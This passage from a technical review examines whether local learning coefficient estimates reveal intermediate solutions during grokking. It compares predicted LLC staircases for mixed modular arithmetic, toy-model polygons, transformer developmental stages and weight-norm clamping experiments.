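More encouragingly, the LLC estimate began to fall sooner in more uneven mixes. In an uneven mix, the network groks the more common operation much faster, so the estimate seems to start falling when the network generalises on that operation, before it generalises on the other. However, the decline does not pause between the two.

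### What the staircase should have looked like

Panickssery and Vaintrob's results give a rough prediction. They found that memorising added about one unit of λ̂ per example and a learned rule added about 8p, or 904 for p = 113. A mix of 65% addition has 10,985 addition problems and 5,915 multiplication problems, so a network that has memorised all of them should have a λ̂ of about 16,900. This should fall to about 6,819 (5,915 + 904) when the addition rule replaces the memorised sums, and to about 1,808 (2 × 904) when the network has both rules.

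| Mix | Examples of each operation | λ̂ with both memorised | λ̂ with one rule | λ̂ with both rules | Share of the fall in the first step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70:30 | 11,830 and 5,070 | 16,900 | 5,974 | 1,808 | 72% |
| 65:35 | 10,985 and 5,915 | 16,900 | 6,819 | 1,808 | 67% |
| 60:40 | 10,140 and 6,760 | 16,900 | 7,664 | 1,808 | 61% |
| 50:50 | 8,450 and 8,450 | 16,900 | 9,354 | 1,808 | 50% |

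The table is only a rough illustration, and it assumes that the network generalises first on the operation with more examples. Its learning coefficients come from small networks without attention, and the amount added per memorised example comes from random tables no larger than 25 by 25. The last column is less sensitive to these estimates than the others. If each memorised example added half as much to the coefficient, the first step at 65:35 would still make up 69% of the fall.

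With an even mix of the two operations, the curve should have two equal steps if the network generalises on them at clearly different times, and one step if it generalises on both at once. Other experiments suggest the times would be close. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) describes a transformer trained only on multiplication modulo 113, with the settings Nanda and colleagues used for addition. The transformer's test loss fell between epochs 9,000 and 14,000, almost exactly when the loss of their addition network did.

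Joint training gives similar results. Xu (2026), in *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking*, trained two-layer transformers on addition and multiplication modulo 97 together, with the same number of examples of each. The networks usually grokked multiplication first, but at four of the five weight decays that led to grokking, the average gap was only 67 to 200 steps, in runs that took about 13,000 to 45,000 steps to grok. At the weakest weight decay, addition was ahead by 866 steps in Xu's averages, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that addition led in only one run, by 100 steps. Xu saved a checkpoint every 100 or 200 steps, so the period when a network had grokked only one operation would often have covered just one or two checkpoints.

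Networks trained on one operation at a time can differ more in when they grok. In *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, transformers took 35,200 steps on average to grok multiplication modulo 97 and 50,800 to grok addition. But the standard deviation for multiplication was 17,470 steps over five seeds, so individual runs may not show a gap that large.

A single decline at an even mix is therefore roughly what we should expect even if the LLC estimate works perfectly. The uneven mixes are a better test, because the author found that one operation grokked much sooner in those runs.

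### What could have hidden a step

Because the loss curves were so noisy, the author plotted rolling averages, which can hide two steps in the LLC curve even when the test losses are clearly separate. Suppose each point is an average over 1,000 epochs and the network generalises abruptly on addition 600 epochs before multiplication. Each test-loss curve becomes a slope 1,000 epochs long, and we can still see that one is 600 epochs ahead of the other. But the LLC curve contains both falls, so it slopes downward for 1,600 epochs, most steeply in the middle, with no flat stretch. It would show a plateau only if the gap were longer than the averaging window, and the write-up doesn't give the window's length.

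The two falls in λ̂ may also overlap without any smoothing. In predicting a staircase, we assumed that the way the network memorizes multiplication doesn't change until the test loss drops. But in Nanda and colleagues' addition run, the circuit formed over 8,000 epochs before the test loss moved. If λ̂ falls gradually as the multiplication circuit forms, it may still be falling when we expect a plateau. This could hide the stage even at an uneven mix, although we might still see the slope change partway down.

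The network may have too much training data. Each operation has 12,769 pairs. If no problem appears twice, the 65:35 mix contains 86% of the addition table and 46% of the multiplication table, whereas Nanda and colleagues trained on 30%. With this much data, the network may start using a rule for addition before it has finished memorising multiplication. It would then never have both sets of answers memorised at the same time, and the curve would lack the top of the first step.

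The author saw the decline start sooner in more uneven mixes. This counts against the extreme case, in which the network masters addition during the rise and only multiplication causes the fall, because a more uneven mix has fewer multiplication examples and the fall should therefore come later. A partial version is still possible, and the height of the peak could reveal it. If the network first memorises everything, the peak should be about the same height at every mix, since the total number of examples never changes. If it doesn't memorise everything first, more uneven mixes should have lower peaks.

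Training on both operations produced large spikes in the loss. The author tried different optimisers, learning-rate schedules and other settings, as well as layer normalisation, which rescales the activations inside the network, but none removed the spikes. At a checkpoint on a spike, the estimator subtracts an unusually high loss, so λ̂ comes out too low. With 16,900 examples and β = 1/log n, nβ is about 1,736, so a spike of 0.5 would lower the estimate by about 870 if the sampled loss stayed the same, which is about a sixth of the smaller step at 65:35. Spikes like this would make a plateau ragged, but they wouldn't turn it into a slope at every mix. They probably did more harm by making the rolling averages necessary.

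The author also mentions a proposed "slingshot mechanism", a repeated instability in training that some researchers consider an essential part of grokking. If they are right, removing the spikes might change the grokking as well as clean up the curves.

The author tried several combinations of sampler settings and warns that the estimates are sensitive to them. Poor settings can change the size of the steps. Suppose the sampler is so hot that it wipes out every memorised answer but leaves learned rules intact. Each memorised example then has a loss of about 4.73, the loss from guessing. λ̂ therefore peaks at 1,736 × 4.73, or about 8,200, instead of 16,900. Once the network has learned the addition rule, the sampler can wipe out only the multiplication answers, which are 35% of the data, so λ̂ falls to about 2,900, and then to nearly zero. The curve is about half as tall, but it still has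 two steps in the right proportions.

The sampler could merge the two steps only if it gave the half-generalised network about the same estimate as the network before or after that stage. For example, the sampler might easily destroy the addition rule until the network has also removed its memorised multiplication answers. The estimate would then stay high until the network had generalised on both operations, so the decline would begin with the slower one. The early declines in the uneven mixes also count against this explanation. Sampling chains that are too short or unstable could still distort the curve in less predictable ways, and only loss traces from the checkpoints in question would rule that out.

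**Shared circuits.** Addition and multiplication look like very different tasks, but a network could solve them in much the same way. Every number from 1 to 112 is a power of 3 modulo 113, and multiplying powers of 3 means adding their exponents:

3^i × 3^j = 3^(i + j)

The exponents wrap around at 112. A network can therefore multiply by rotating around a circle, as it does for addition, if it places the numbers in the order 1, 3, 9, 27, 81, 17 and so on. The exponent is called the discrete logarithm, hence the title of *The Discrete-Log Clock*. (Zero isn't a power of 3, so the network has to handle it separately.) The two operations need different arrangements of the numbers but could use the same mechanism for combining angles. Some indirect evidence suggests that learning one operation helps a network learn related ones. In *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties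 in Grokked Transformers* (2024), training on mixtures of similar operations, such as a + b and ab + b, promoted grokking.

Sharing of this kind wouldn't hide a step. The second rule would add less complexity because part of its circuit would already exist, but the network would still have to get rid of 5,915 memorised products. If the second rule added no complexity, the second drop at 65:35 would grow from about 5,000 to 5,900. Sharing could merge the steps only if it made the network generalise on both operations at the same time, in which case the two test losses would also fall together.

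There may have been no second step at the uneven mixes. If there was one, smoothing and overlap are the most likely reasons the curve didn't show it, perhaps along with the large training sets. The experiment gives us a reason to doubt that an LLC curve shows stages by default, but we can't tell from it whether a cleaner curve would.

### A repeat that would decide it

A better experiment would start with a longer gap, which we could get by training on 35% of one table and 30% of the other. If each 1% cut in the data lengthens the delay by 40–50%, as in Power and colleagues' permutation task, the second operation would take five to eight times as long as the first. Both fractions are small enough for the network to memorise first, and the two steps would be nearly the same size. Joint training may shorten the gap, so we should do a few trial runs before estimating the LLC.

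Training also has to be stable enough to need no rolling average. Each seed should have its own curve, with error bars from several sampling chains at every checkpoint. Even if there is no flat stretch, we can check how much of the fall is complete when the network has generalised on one operation but not the other. This share should change with the mix, from about half at 50:50 to about 72% at 70:30. If it stayed the same for every mix, that would mean λ̂ isn't adding up the contributions of the two operations in the way the staircase assumes.

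The most useful extension would be to estimate the LLC separately on each operation's training examples. Starting from the same checkpoint, the sampler would use only the addition loss for one estimate and only the multiplication loss for the other. At 65:35, we expect the addition estimate to fall from about 11,000 to 900 when addition generalises, and the multiplication estimate to fall from about 5,900 to 900 later on. If both do this while the joint curve shows a single decline, the joint curve fails to show a real stage. If the separate estimates fall at the same time even though the test losses fall at different times, the problem lies in the LLC estimates.

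Separate estimates would also measure how much the two operations share. In a bowl-shaped basin, a direction that affects both operations adds its ½ once to the joint LLC but once to each of the separate ones, so

λ_add + λ_mul − λ_joint = ½ × (number of shared directions)

At a minimum of the joint loss, the slopes of the addition and multiplication losses cancel out, but neither has to be zero. A chain that follows only the addition loss may therefore reduce that loss at the expense of multiplication, which lowers the estimate. The slopes should be small once the network fits all its training examples, but we would need to measure them at each checkpoint.

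Xu has already used the same approach with another measure, calculating the most negative curvature of each operation's loss at checkpoints of the joint runs. At step 5,000 in one run, it was −35.0 for multiplication and −22.8 for addition, so measurements on the same weights can differ between operations. The negative curvature also means that these checkpoints aren't minima, so LLC estimates there may be unreliable.

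Xu's runs on three operations would be a good test of this. The third operation was x² + y² modulo 97. In one run with a weight decay of 1, the network reached 90% test accuracy on multiplication at step 17,900, on the sum of squares at step 24,800 and on addition at step 30,500. Checkpoints were saved at least every 200 steps, so each gap contains more than 25 of them. All three operations had the same number of training examples, so the LLC estimate should drop three times by similar amounts. The other two seeds at this weight decay generalised in the same order but with much shorter gaps, from 700 to 1,800 steps, so they would also show how long a state has to last to be visible in the curve.

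## Where have plateaus been matched to identified solutions?

Plateaus have been matched to solutions most clearly in a toy network that compresses six inputs into two numbers, where each plateau corresponds to a known geometric arrangement of the weights. In small transformers, researchers have linked changes in the LLC estimate to particular skills, though less exactly. None of these networks was grokking. Their loss was usually still falling and their LLC estimate mostly rose from one solution to the next, whereas in grokking the training loss is already close to zero and the estimate falls.

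### Polygons in a toy model

Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, studied the kind of network that Lakkapragada later used to test the Arrhenius idea. Superposition means storing more features than there are dimensions to hold them. The network compresses six inputs into two hidden numbers and then tries to reconstruct all six:

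f(x) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

W has two rows and six columns, and b holds one bias per output. In every example, exactly one input is non-zero, with a value between 0 and 1. Each column of W corresponds to one input and has two entries, so we can draw it as an arrow in the plane.

Chen and colleagues proved that certain regular polygons are critical points, where the loss has no slope. In the 5-gon, the network represents five inputs as arrows of equal length pointing to the corners of a pentagon, and ignores the sixth. In the 6-gon, every input has an arrow. The network can do slightly better on an ignored input by always outputting that input's average value, 1/12. A plus sign marks each such input. A minus sign marks an arrow whose output the network switches off with a large negative bias.

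For some of these solutions, we can find the exact LLC by counting the directions that matter. The network has 18 weights, 12 in W and 6 in b. Rotating all the arrows together changes nothing, so 17 directions matter at the 6-gon, and the LLC is half that number, λ = 8.5. At the 5-gon, small changes to the sixth arrow and its bias also have no effect, which removes three more directions and gives λ = 7.

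| Arrangement | Inputs reconstructed | Inputs set to their average | Loss | Exact λ | Estimate λ̂ (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4++− | 3 | 2 | 0.153 | not known | 4.1 (0.7) |
| 4+ | 4 | 1 | 0.104 | not known | 5.8 (1.5) |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 0.069 | 7 | 7.7 (0.9) |
| 5+ | 5 | 1 | 0.062 | 8.5 | 9.9 (1.3) |
| 6 | 6 | 0 | 0.048 | 8.5 | 9.0 (0.6) |

In the main example, the network passes through the first three rows in order. The loss stays flat at each arrangement and then drops suddenly, and λ̂ jumps up at each drop. Chen and colleagues call this pattern "opposing staircases". Every transition they report in training raises λ̂.

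This match is convincing because the polygons come from analysing the loss and the arrows show which polygon the network has reached, so the identification doesn't depend on the LLC. The solutions also recur across runs, with the step from 4+ to 5 occurring in the main example and in three of the seven further runs in the appendix. But those runs were the only ones among 30 seeds to have any transition, and Chen and colleagues started them near a 4-gon to make transitions easier to observe. The loss curve also has the same plateaus as the LLC curve, so in this model the LLC doesn't reveal anything that the loss curve doesn't show.

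The arrangements in the last two rows of the table both have an exact λ of 8.5, but their estimates differ by 0.9, so a step of that size on an LLC curve could be estimation error. Chen and colleagues had to choose smaller sampler steps for the simpler arrangements, because otherwise the chains escaped to solutions with lower loss. When they used the same settings throughout, as in their training curves, some estimates were negative, although their order was still correct.

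They could also check whether training follows the Bayesian preference. By the free-energy formula, with a constant added for the prior, the posterior should switch from the 5-gon to the 6-gon where

0.02055n = 1.5 ln n + 2.75

This gives n ≈ 601, and sampling the posterior directly showed the switch between 600 and 700 examples. But none of the trained networks made this switch during training, even with 1,000 examples. The theory correctly predicts which solution the posterior prefers, but ordinary training stops at another one. This supports the view that the delay in grokking depends on the optimiser as well as on how the theory ranks the solutions.

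### How two transformer runs were divided into stages

For larger networks, nobody has a list of possible solutions to compare the plateaus with. In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2025) therefore started with the LLC curve, used it to divide training into stages, and then looked for what had changed in each stage.

They trained two transformers. One was a language model with two layers of attention heads and about 3 million weights, which learned to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in ordinary text. The other had about 50,000 weights and learned linear regression in context. Each of its training sequences contained pairs of inputs and outputs that followed a new linear rule, with some noise. The network had to work out the rule from the earlier pairs and predict the next output.

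To find the stage boundaries, they smoothed the LLC curve and measured its slope against the logarithm of training time. A boundary is a point where the slope is zero, or where its magnitude reaches a local minimum below a chosen threshold. They call these points plateaus, though they may be only brief pauses, and define stages as the periods of change between them.

| Stage | Training steps | Change in test loss | Change in λ̂ | What they found |
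|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language 1 | 0–900 | −2.33 | +26.4 | Predicts from the current token alone |
| Language 2 | 900–6,500 | −1.22 | +22.5 | Uses position, learns common phrases |
| Language 3 | 6,500–8,500 | −0.18 | −1.57 | Previous-token heads form |
| Language 4 | 8,500–17,000 | −0.40 | +8.62 | Induction heads form |
| Language 5 | 17,000–50,000 | −0.34 | +1.77 | Nothing significant |
| Regression 1 | 0–1,000 | −0.32 | +21.4 | Predicts zero whatever the context |
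| Regression 2 | 1,000–40,000 | −2.21 | +149 | Learns from the context |
| Regression 3 | 40,000–126,000 | −0.07 | −12.3 | Gets worse on unusually large inputs |
| Regression 4 | 126,000–320,000 | −0.05 | −44.1 | Same decline, more weights collapse |
| Regression 5 | 320,000–500,000 | −0.029 | +3.56 | Nothing significant |

Only four of the eight boundaries are peaks or troughs, where λ̂ changes direction. At the other four, λ̂ moves in the same direction before and after, so whether they count as boundaries depends on the threshold and the amount of smoothing. Because the slope is measured against the logarithm of the training step, a steady rise of 1 per 10,000 steps has a slope of 0.1 at step 1,000 but 4 at step 40,000, so a slow drift is more likely to count as a pause early in training than late.

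Across five seeds, every language model went through the first four stages, and in three of them the fifth stage split further. All five regression transformers went through the same five stages. This is much stronger evidence that the stages recur than any published LLC curve provides for grokking.

### What the networks had learned

Two of the boundaries come close to matching a plateau with a solution, because near each one the network approximately follows a rule we can write down. Around the end of the first language stage, the model's predictions were closest to the bigram frequencies (how often each token follows the current one), with a score within 0.3 of the best possible value. Slightly after the end of the first regression stage, the regression transformer's predictions were closest to zero, the best prediction for a network that ignores the context. However, both boundaries depend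 on the threshold, and the regression one is also clearly visible in the loss.

The later language stages correspond to parts of a mechanism rather than complete solutions. During the second stage, the model began to use the position of each token. Hoogland and colleagues tested this by setting the learned position information to zero, which barely changed the loss before the stage boundary but increased it afterwards. The model also got much better at common sequences of three and four tokens.

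In the third and fourth stages, the model built an induction circuit, which copies patterns from earlier in the text. A previous-token head in the first layer lets each token carry information about the one before it. An induction head in the second layer then finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it. For example, once "Dursley" has appeared in a text, the model can predict "ley" when "Durs" appears again. Hoogland and colleagues measured how strongly each head attended to the relevant tokens in random sequences. Two first-layer heads became previous-token heads over the third and fourth stages, and two second-layer heads became induction heads during the fourth.

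The induction circuit is the part of this account that Hoogland and colleagues could specify in advance, because Olsson and colleagues had already described it. Hoogland and colleagues chose the same architecture to allow comparison. They looked for most of the other changes after drawing the boundaries, using many measurements. With so many measurements and only five broad stages, at least one is likely to change in nearly every stage. A stricter test would place the boundaries at random many times and count how often the measurements line up with them equally well.

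Some changes clearly don't match the stages. The future induction heads began to read from first-layer heads near the start of the second language stage, long before the circuit had any visible effect. In the regression transformer, performance late in the sequence stopped improving around step 23,000, in the middle of a stage. Removing the position information is the only test described here that intervenes in the network. The attention scores show that the heads formed at about the right time, but not that their formation changed the LLC.

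The evidence is weakest for the third language stage, where λ̂ falls by only 1.57 and Hoogland and colleagues don't know why. The network isn't at a minimum, so the sampler can slide downhill. With their settings (nβ = 21.7 and γ = 100), the sliding error from the bowl example is about −4.7|g|², where |g| is the length of the gradient. An increase in |g| from zero to 0.6 would produce the whole fall. The dip recurs across seeds, but the estimator could make the same error in every run.

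### A large fall at almost constant loss

The third and fourth regression stages are the most relevant to grokking. They last for 280,000 of the 500,000 steps. Over that time the test loss falls by only 0.12, less than 5% of its total fall, so the change could be easy to miss from the loss alone. Meanwhile, λ̂ falls by about 56, a third of what it had gained in the first two stages. This drop is too large to be sampling noise, since repeated estimates at the same checkpoint have a standard deviation of about 4.2.

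Unlike in grokking, the network gets slightly better on typical sequences and worse on sequences with unusually large inputs. The LLC estimate can therefore fall while the network becomes less robust, so a fall alone isn't a sign of generalisation.

Many weights in the normalisation layers shrink to zero. The last of these layers multiplies each of 64 dimensions by its own weight before the network computes its prediction. By the end, the prediction depends on only a handful of dimensions. Hoogland and colleagues conjecture that this explains part of the fall, because the output no longer responds to many of the weights.

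The conjecture is plausible, but the final layer's own contribution to the true LLC doesn't fall. Each dimension's effect depends on the product of a normalisation weight and a readout weight, as in the two-weight network w₁w₂x, and such a pair contributes ½ to the LLC whether or not its product is zero. A fall in the true LLC would have to come from earlier weights that write to dimensions the network no longer reads.

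The LLC estimate λ̂ can fall even if the true LLC doesn't. With the regression settings (nβ = 66.7 and γ = 13.3), the sampler mostly misses directions whose curvature is below about 0.2. If the curvature in one direction shrinks from 1 to 0.02, its contribution to λ̂ drops from 0.42 to 0.05, but its contribution to the true LLC stays at ½. Shrinking weights could have this effect in many directions at once. The network has changed either way, but we can't treat the fall of 56 as the number of effective parameters it has lost.

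### Estimates for one part of the network

An LLC estimate for a whole network may stay flat when changes within the network cancel out, for example when one attention head becomes more complex while another becomes simpler. Hoogland and colleagues point to later work in which Wang and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring the LLC for separate parts of a network and on different kinds of data. Wang's team used these refined LLCs to study how attention heads differentiate and specialise.

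To estimate the LLC of one head, we let the sampler change only that head's weights and hold all the others fixed at their checkpoint values. In the fourth language stage, previous-token heads in one layer and induction heads in the next are both still developing. The whole-network curve shows a single rise of 8.62, but separate estimates give each head its own curve. To refine the LLC by data, we measure the loss on only one kind of example, as in the separate addition and multiplication estimates suggested for the two-operation network.

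The estimates for the parts needn't add up to the estimate for the whole. For the loss (w₁ + w₂)², λ is ½, but each weight also has λ = ½ when the other is fixed, so the parts add up to twice the total. For (w₁w₂)² at the origin, λ is also ½, but changing either weight alone doesn't change the loss, so both parts have λ = 0. A flat curve for one head therefore doesn't prove that the head is irrelevant, because its importance may only appear when another part changes too.

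### A general solution that appears and then gives way

Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, studied a version of the regression task with two known solutions. Instead of inventing a new rule for every sequence, they drew the rules from a fixed set of M. A network can then predict in two ways:

- Ridge regression fits a linear rule to the pairs seen so far, with a penalty on large coefficients. It works equally well for rules outside the set.
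- The memorising method compares the pairs with all M stored rules and averages those rules, giving more weight to the ones that fit better. It is more accurate on the training rules but does badly on new ones.

The experiments trained two-layer transformers with 2.65 million weights for 150,000 steps. The number of training rules, M, ranged from 1 to 32,768, and there was also a setting with an unlimited supply. For M up to 128, the finished networks memorised the rules, and from 362 upwards they used something close to ridge regression. Between M = 16 and M = 128, the networks first moved towards ridge regression and then away from it. With M = 128, the loss on new rules was lowest around step 14,700 and then rose as the network specialised.

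This is good evidence that a network can pass through an identifiable solution and abandon it. Carroll and colleagues found this from the loss on new rules and a map of the networks' predictions over time, not from the LLC curve. They caution that turning points on such maps can be artefacts, but rely on those in theirs because the loss is consistent with them. In our terms, such a run contains only a generalising solution followed by a memorising one, the reverse of the usual order in grokking.

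Carroll and colleagues used the LLC to explain the reversal. Networks should learn ridge regression first if it is simpler, then switch to memorisation because it has a lower loss. They estimated the LLC only for finished networks. As predicted, the estimate for memorising networks rose with the number of stored rules, M, and passed the level for ridge regression at about the M where the temporary ridge stage begins. Contrary to the theory, it stopped rising above M = 32, but the networks may have memorised the larger sets incompletely.

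The explanation also doesn't easily account for the results at large M. Bayesian learning should eventually favour memorisation for any finite set of rules, yet above the threshold the transformers never moved from ridge regression to memorisation. Carroll and colleagues also note that this trade-off doesn't cover grokking, where complexity falls. They suggest that the smaller terms of the free-energy formula could explain such a transition. For that to happen, something other than a lower loss, such as the prior, would have to favour a memorising solution with a higher LLC at first.

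### A plateau in a sorting network

*Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* reports a long plateau followed by a fall, a pattern that the two-solution hypothesis allows for grokking. The network has one layer with two attention heads and learns to sort ten different numbers between 0 and 50. At each position, a head finds the smallest number in the list that is larger than the current one and copies it to the output.

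During the first hundred steps, the loss falls steeply and the LLC estimate rises. Both then level off. On this plateau, the two heads cover overlapping ranges of numbers. Later the heads divide the numbers between them, and the LLC estimate drops moderately, then levels off again. This drop also occurs without weight decay.

We can see the two arrangements in the weights by multiplying the matrices that determine which number each head copies. The result is a table with high values along the diagonal for the numbers a head handles. On the plateau, the two heads' diagonals overlap, and after the fall they cover separate ranges. The final stage is taken to start when the combined rank of the heads' matrices begins to drop. This measure is independent of the LLC, which makes the match more convincing than if the boundary came from the LLC curve alone.

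Whether the plateau is an intermediate solution depends on how strictly we read "a distinct way of computing the output". The heads sort by the same method before and after, and only how they divide the work changes. The network sorts unseen lists as accurately as training lists throughout, so generalisation is not delayed. The change is also visible in the ordinary loss, which drops in the final stage too. Only the loss on lists with more closely spaced numbers does not improve.

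A second run, trained on such closely spaced lists, started in the same way, but one head gradually handled fewer numbers and then switched to suppressing copying, correcting the other head. The spacing of the numbers in the training data therefore affects which final solution the network reaches.

### Why modular addition may have fewer plateaus

In the toy model and the language model, each solution leaves an error that the next one can reduce. A pentagon in the toy model leaves out one input, and a language model that predicts from the current token alone doesn't use the rest of the text. The next solution is usually more complex, so the LLC estimate rises as the loss falls.

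A network that has memorised its modular addition examples has almost no training loss left. Learning another partial skill can't lower the loss by much, so the usual cause of a stepwise rise in the local learning coefficient is missing. The network can still move to a simpler solution, as the regression and sorting transformers did without weight decay. But their loss was also falling slightly, so we can't infer from them what would happen if only the solution became simpler.

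Modular addition also has no obvious partial solution, since even a single circle gives the correct sum. Composing permutations has one, which is to learn only whether the answer is even or odd (its sign). This lowers the loss from 4.79, the value for guessing, to 4.09. Like the skills in the language model, it is separable, and we can test for it without the LLC. An LLC curve for this task could have a plateau whose solution we can name in advance, provided the network learns the sign well before the rest and memorised answers don't obscure it.

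## Does it show anything that simpler measures miss?

In a typical grokking run, the LLC estimate probably doesn't show much that simpler measures miss. The weight norm takes one line of code to compute and follows the test loss much as the LLC estimate does. The estimate diverges from the Hessian trace, but only after the network has generalised. None of the measures compared here has revealed an intermediate solution. However, theory doesn't tie the LLC to the weight norm, so a suitable experiment could separate the two.

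### The weight norm follows test loss too

When the DevInterp developers posted the LLC curve from their grokking example, a reader asked how well the weight norm would track the test loss. Another reader trained almost the same network, with full-batch steps and half the table as training data, and found that the norm also tracked the test loss. One of the developers repeated the plot and concluded that the LLC and the norm measure the same thing in this set-up, though not in more complex ones.

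In a larger informal experiment, the experimenters trained 10,000 networks on pairs for which two different operations on 24 elements give the same answer, so a network could generalise in two ways. About 7% of the networks learned one operation or the other. Those that learned the more common one tended to have a lower norm, a lower λ̂ and a lower training loss. But λ̂ correlated so closely with the training loss that these experimenters also couldn't tell which measure mattered.

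The same project includes an LLC curve for composing permutations of five objects, which formal papers on grokking seem to lack. λ̂ was low at the start, high while the network only memorised, and low again after it generalised. It matched the gap between training and test accuracy better than the other complexity measures tested. There is no mention of a stage at which the network had learned only the sign of the permutation.

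In theory, the norm and the LLC have no general connection. Suppose a Bayesian learner starts from a Gaussian prior, a bell curve of width σ around zero for every weight. The prior then adds a term to the free energy:

F ≈ nLₙ(w*) + λ log n + ‖w*‖²/(2σ²) + smaller terms and a constant

The LLC multiplies log n, while the weight norm appears in a term that doesn't grow with n. The two can also vary separately. For example, the network w₁w₂x computes 6x with weights (1, 6) or (2, 3). The norm is 6.1 for the first pair and 3.6 for the second, but the LLC is ½ for both.

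λ̂ can also move independently of the weight norm in trained networks. In the later stages of Hoogland and colleagues' regression transformer, λ̂ fell while the weight norm grew, but that network wasn't grokking. Lau reportedly has grokking runs that end with a very large norm and a small LLC, which would be a closer counterexample, but they appear to be unpublished.

### The case for weight decay alone

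A sceptic can accept all this and still say that the LLC explains nothing about grokking. *Omnigrok* (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, 2022) gave the original account based on the weight norm. Plotted against the norm, the training loss is shaped like an L and the test loss like a U. The network can't fit anything when the norm is very small, fits the training examples but fails on new ones when it is large, and does well on both in between. A network that starts with large weights quickly reaches the flat part of the L, and weight decay then slowly shrinks the norm until the network reaches the bottom of the U.

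Once the training loss is close to zero, weight decay is the main influence on how the weights change, and on modular addition it favours the Fourier circuit. In this account, λ̂ falls only because the solution with the smaller norm also happens to be simpler.

Google PAIR train a network to classify whether the first three of thirty binary digits contain an odd number of 1s. With only 1,200 training sequences, the network can memorise them by using the other 27 digits too. Once it has learned the rule, the weights on those 27 digits are unnecessary, so weight decay can remove them. The weight norm would then fall, and λ̂ probably would too, and explaining the change wouldn't require singular learning theory.

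The free-energy formula is a weaker reply to this than it seems. A grokking run has a fixed n, so it matters little which term would win as n grows. Weight decay also isn't always equivalent to a fixed prior. If we add a penalty (μ/2)‖w‖² to the average loss, the corresponding term in the free energy is (nμ/2)‖w‖², which grows faster than log n. Take n = 3,830, μ = 0.0001 and two solutions with norms of 60 and 40. The penalty favours the smaller one by 383, as much as an LLC difference of 46 would. (AdamW, a common optimiser in grokking experiments, shrinks the weights directly, so its weight decay doesn't correspond exactly to such a penalty.)

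The estimator could also make λ̂ change with the weight norm when the true LLC doesn't. For the loss ½(w₁w₂ − c)², the only nonzero curvature at a minimum is w₁² + w₂², the squared norm. Suppose c is small and weight decay reduces this curvature from 1 to 0.1 without changing w₁w₂. At nβ = 30 and γ = 5, the settings that Cullen and colleagues appear to have used, λ̂ falls from 0.43 to 0.19, although the true LLC stays at ½ and the network computes the same function.

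### What happens when the norm can't change

If the norm matters, changing it directly should change the delay. Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026) tested this on a small network with one hidden layer in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*. They first trained it freely on addition modulo 59 and recorded its norm when test accuracy reached 90%. This critical norm was about 55 and varied by 1–2% when they changed the fraction of data used for training from 30% to 65%.

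They then repeated the training with the norm clamped. After each step, they multiplied all the weights by a single factor to bring the norm back to a chosen value. Runs with the same seed started from the same weights and used the same training pairs, so only the clamp differed. The table gives the median over 16 seeds at a learning rate of 0.001.

| Clamped norm | Multiple of the critical norm | Steps until 90% test accuracy |
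|---|---|---|
| 46.4 | 0.85 | 1,492 |
| 54.6 | 1.00 | 4,077 |
| 62.8 | 1.15 | 13,426 |
| 71.0 | 1.30 | 27,925 |

The network generalised at every norm in the table, so its norm doesn't have to reach a particular value first. The time to generalise grew roughly as exp(7.5ρ), where ρ is the multiple in the second column, so raising ρ by 0.1 about doubled it. The growth slowed above ρ = 1.25. At the highest norm, no seed generalised within 20,000 steps, so if training had stopped there, it would have looked as if the clamp prevented grokking.

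The same exponent fitted four moduli from 41 to 71. An attention model without layer normalisation followed a similar law with an exponent about twice as large. With layer normalisation, clamping had only a weak effect, because rescaling most of the weights then hardly changes the output.

Truong and colleagues conclude that the norm matters far more than the learning rate, changing the delay by a factor of about 19 compared with about 2. The learning rate's effect depends on the norm. Raising the learning rate eightfold shortened the delay by a factor of 3.2 at the critical norm and about 1.7 at higher norms. They also say that no setting of weight decay reaches the slow states with norms of 63 to 71. But their free runs with a weight decay of 0.3 generalised at a norm of about 63, so this claim needs a test with weaker weight decay than they used to support it.

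Clamping the norm at a higher value also makes the network's outputs larger. Truong (2026) separated the two effects in a follow-up, *What Does the Weight Norm Control in Grokking?*, by dividing the outputs by a fixed number before computing the loss, which leaves the weights and their norm unchanged. At p = 59, raising the norm by 15% increased the delay from 3,675 steps to 12,600. Dividing the outputs by 1.5, which brought them back to about their original size, cut it to 4,700. By Truong's estimate, restoring the output size removes 83% of the added delay at p = 59 and 89% at p = 97. The time to memorise hardly changed.

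This result is for cross-entropy loss. With squared error, which Cullen and colleagues used for their quadratic network, raising the norm had about half the effect, and the size of the outputs didn't explain it. So we can't assume that the norm acts the same way in the runs with the best LLC curve.

A falling weight norm isn't necessary for grokking either. *Omnigrok* had already reported grokking on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. *Progress Measures for Grokking on Real-World Tasks* (2024) describes a similar three-layer network, trained with a different loss function, that grokked while its weight norm increased.

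So the norm can strongly influence how long a network takes to generalise. This weakens any argument that the LLC must be driving the transition because λ̂ falls at the right time. The norm usually falls then too, and we have direct evidence that changing it affects the timing. However, this evidence doesn't tell us which solution the network is using before it generalises, which is what we wanted the LLC for. It is also compatible with the view of Cullen and colleagues, who use the LLC to rank basins and attribute the timing to the optimiser.

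The clamp also suggests a way to tell the two measures apart. In a clamped run, the norm stays constant while the network goes from memorising to generalising, so a plot of the norm can't show the transition. If λ̂ still fell, it would be detecting something that the norm can't, but if it stayed flat, the sceptics would have a much stronger case.

The sampler would probably need Panickssery and Vaintrob's correction for a sloping loss, because a clamped network could often lower its training loss by scaling up its weights.

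### Why the Hessian trace can rise while the LLC falls

The Hessian trace adds up the curvature of the loss along every weight. Computing the whole matrix of second derivatives, H, is impractical for most networks, so Cullen and colleagues estimated the trace with Hutchinson's method. This method computes zᵀHz for a random vector z, for instance one with entries of +1 and −1. The terms that mix different weights cancel on average, which leaves the trace. Cullen and colleagues averaged zᵀHz over 100 random vectors at each checkpoint.

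The trace peaked and fell along with λ̂ until the end of the grokking transition. After both accuracies levelled off, λ̂ kept falling while the trace began to rise.

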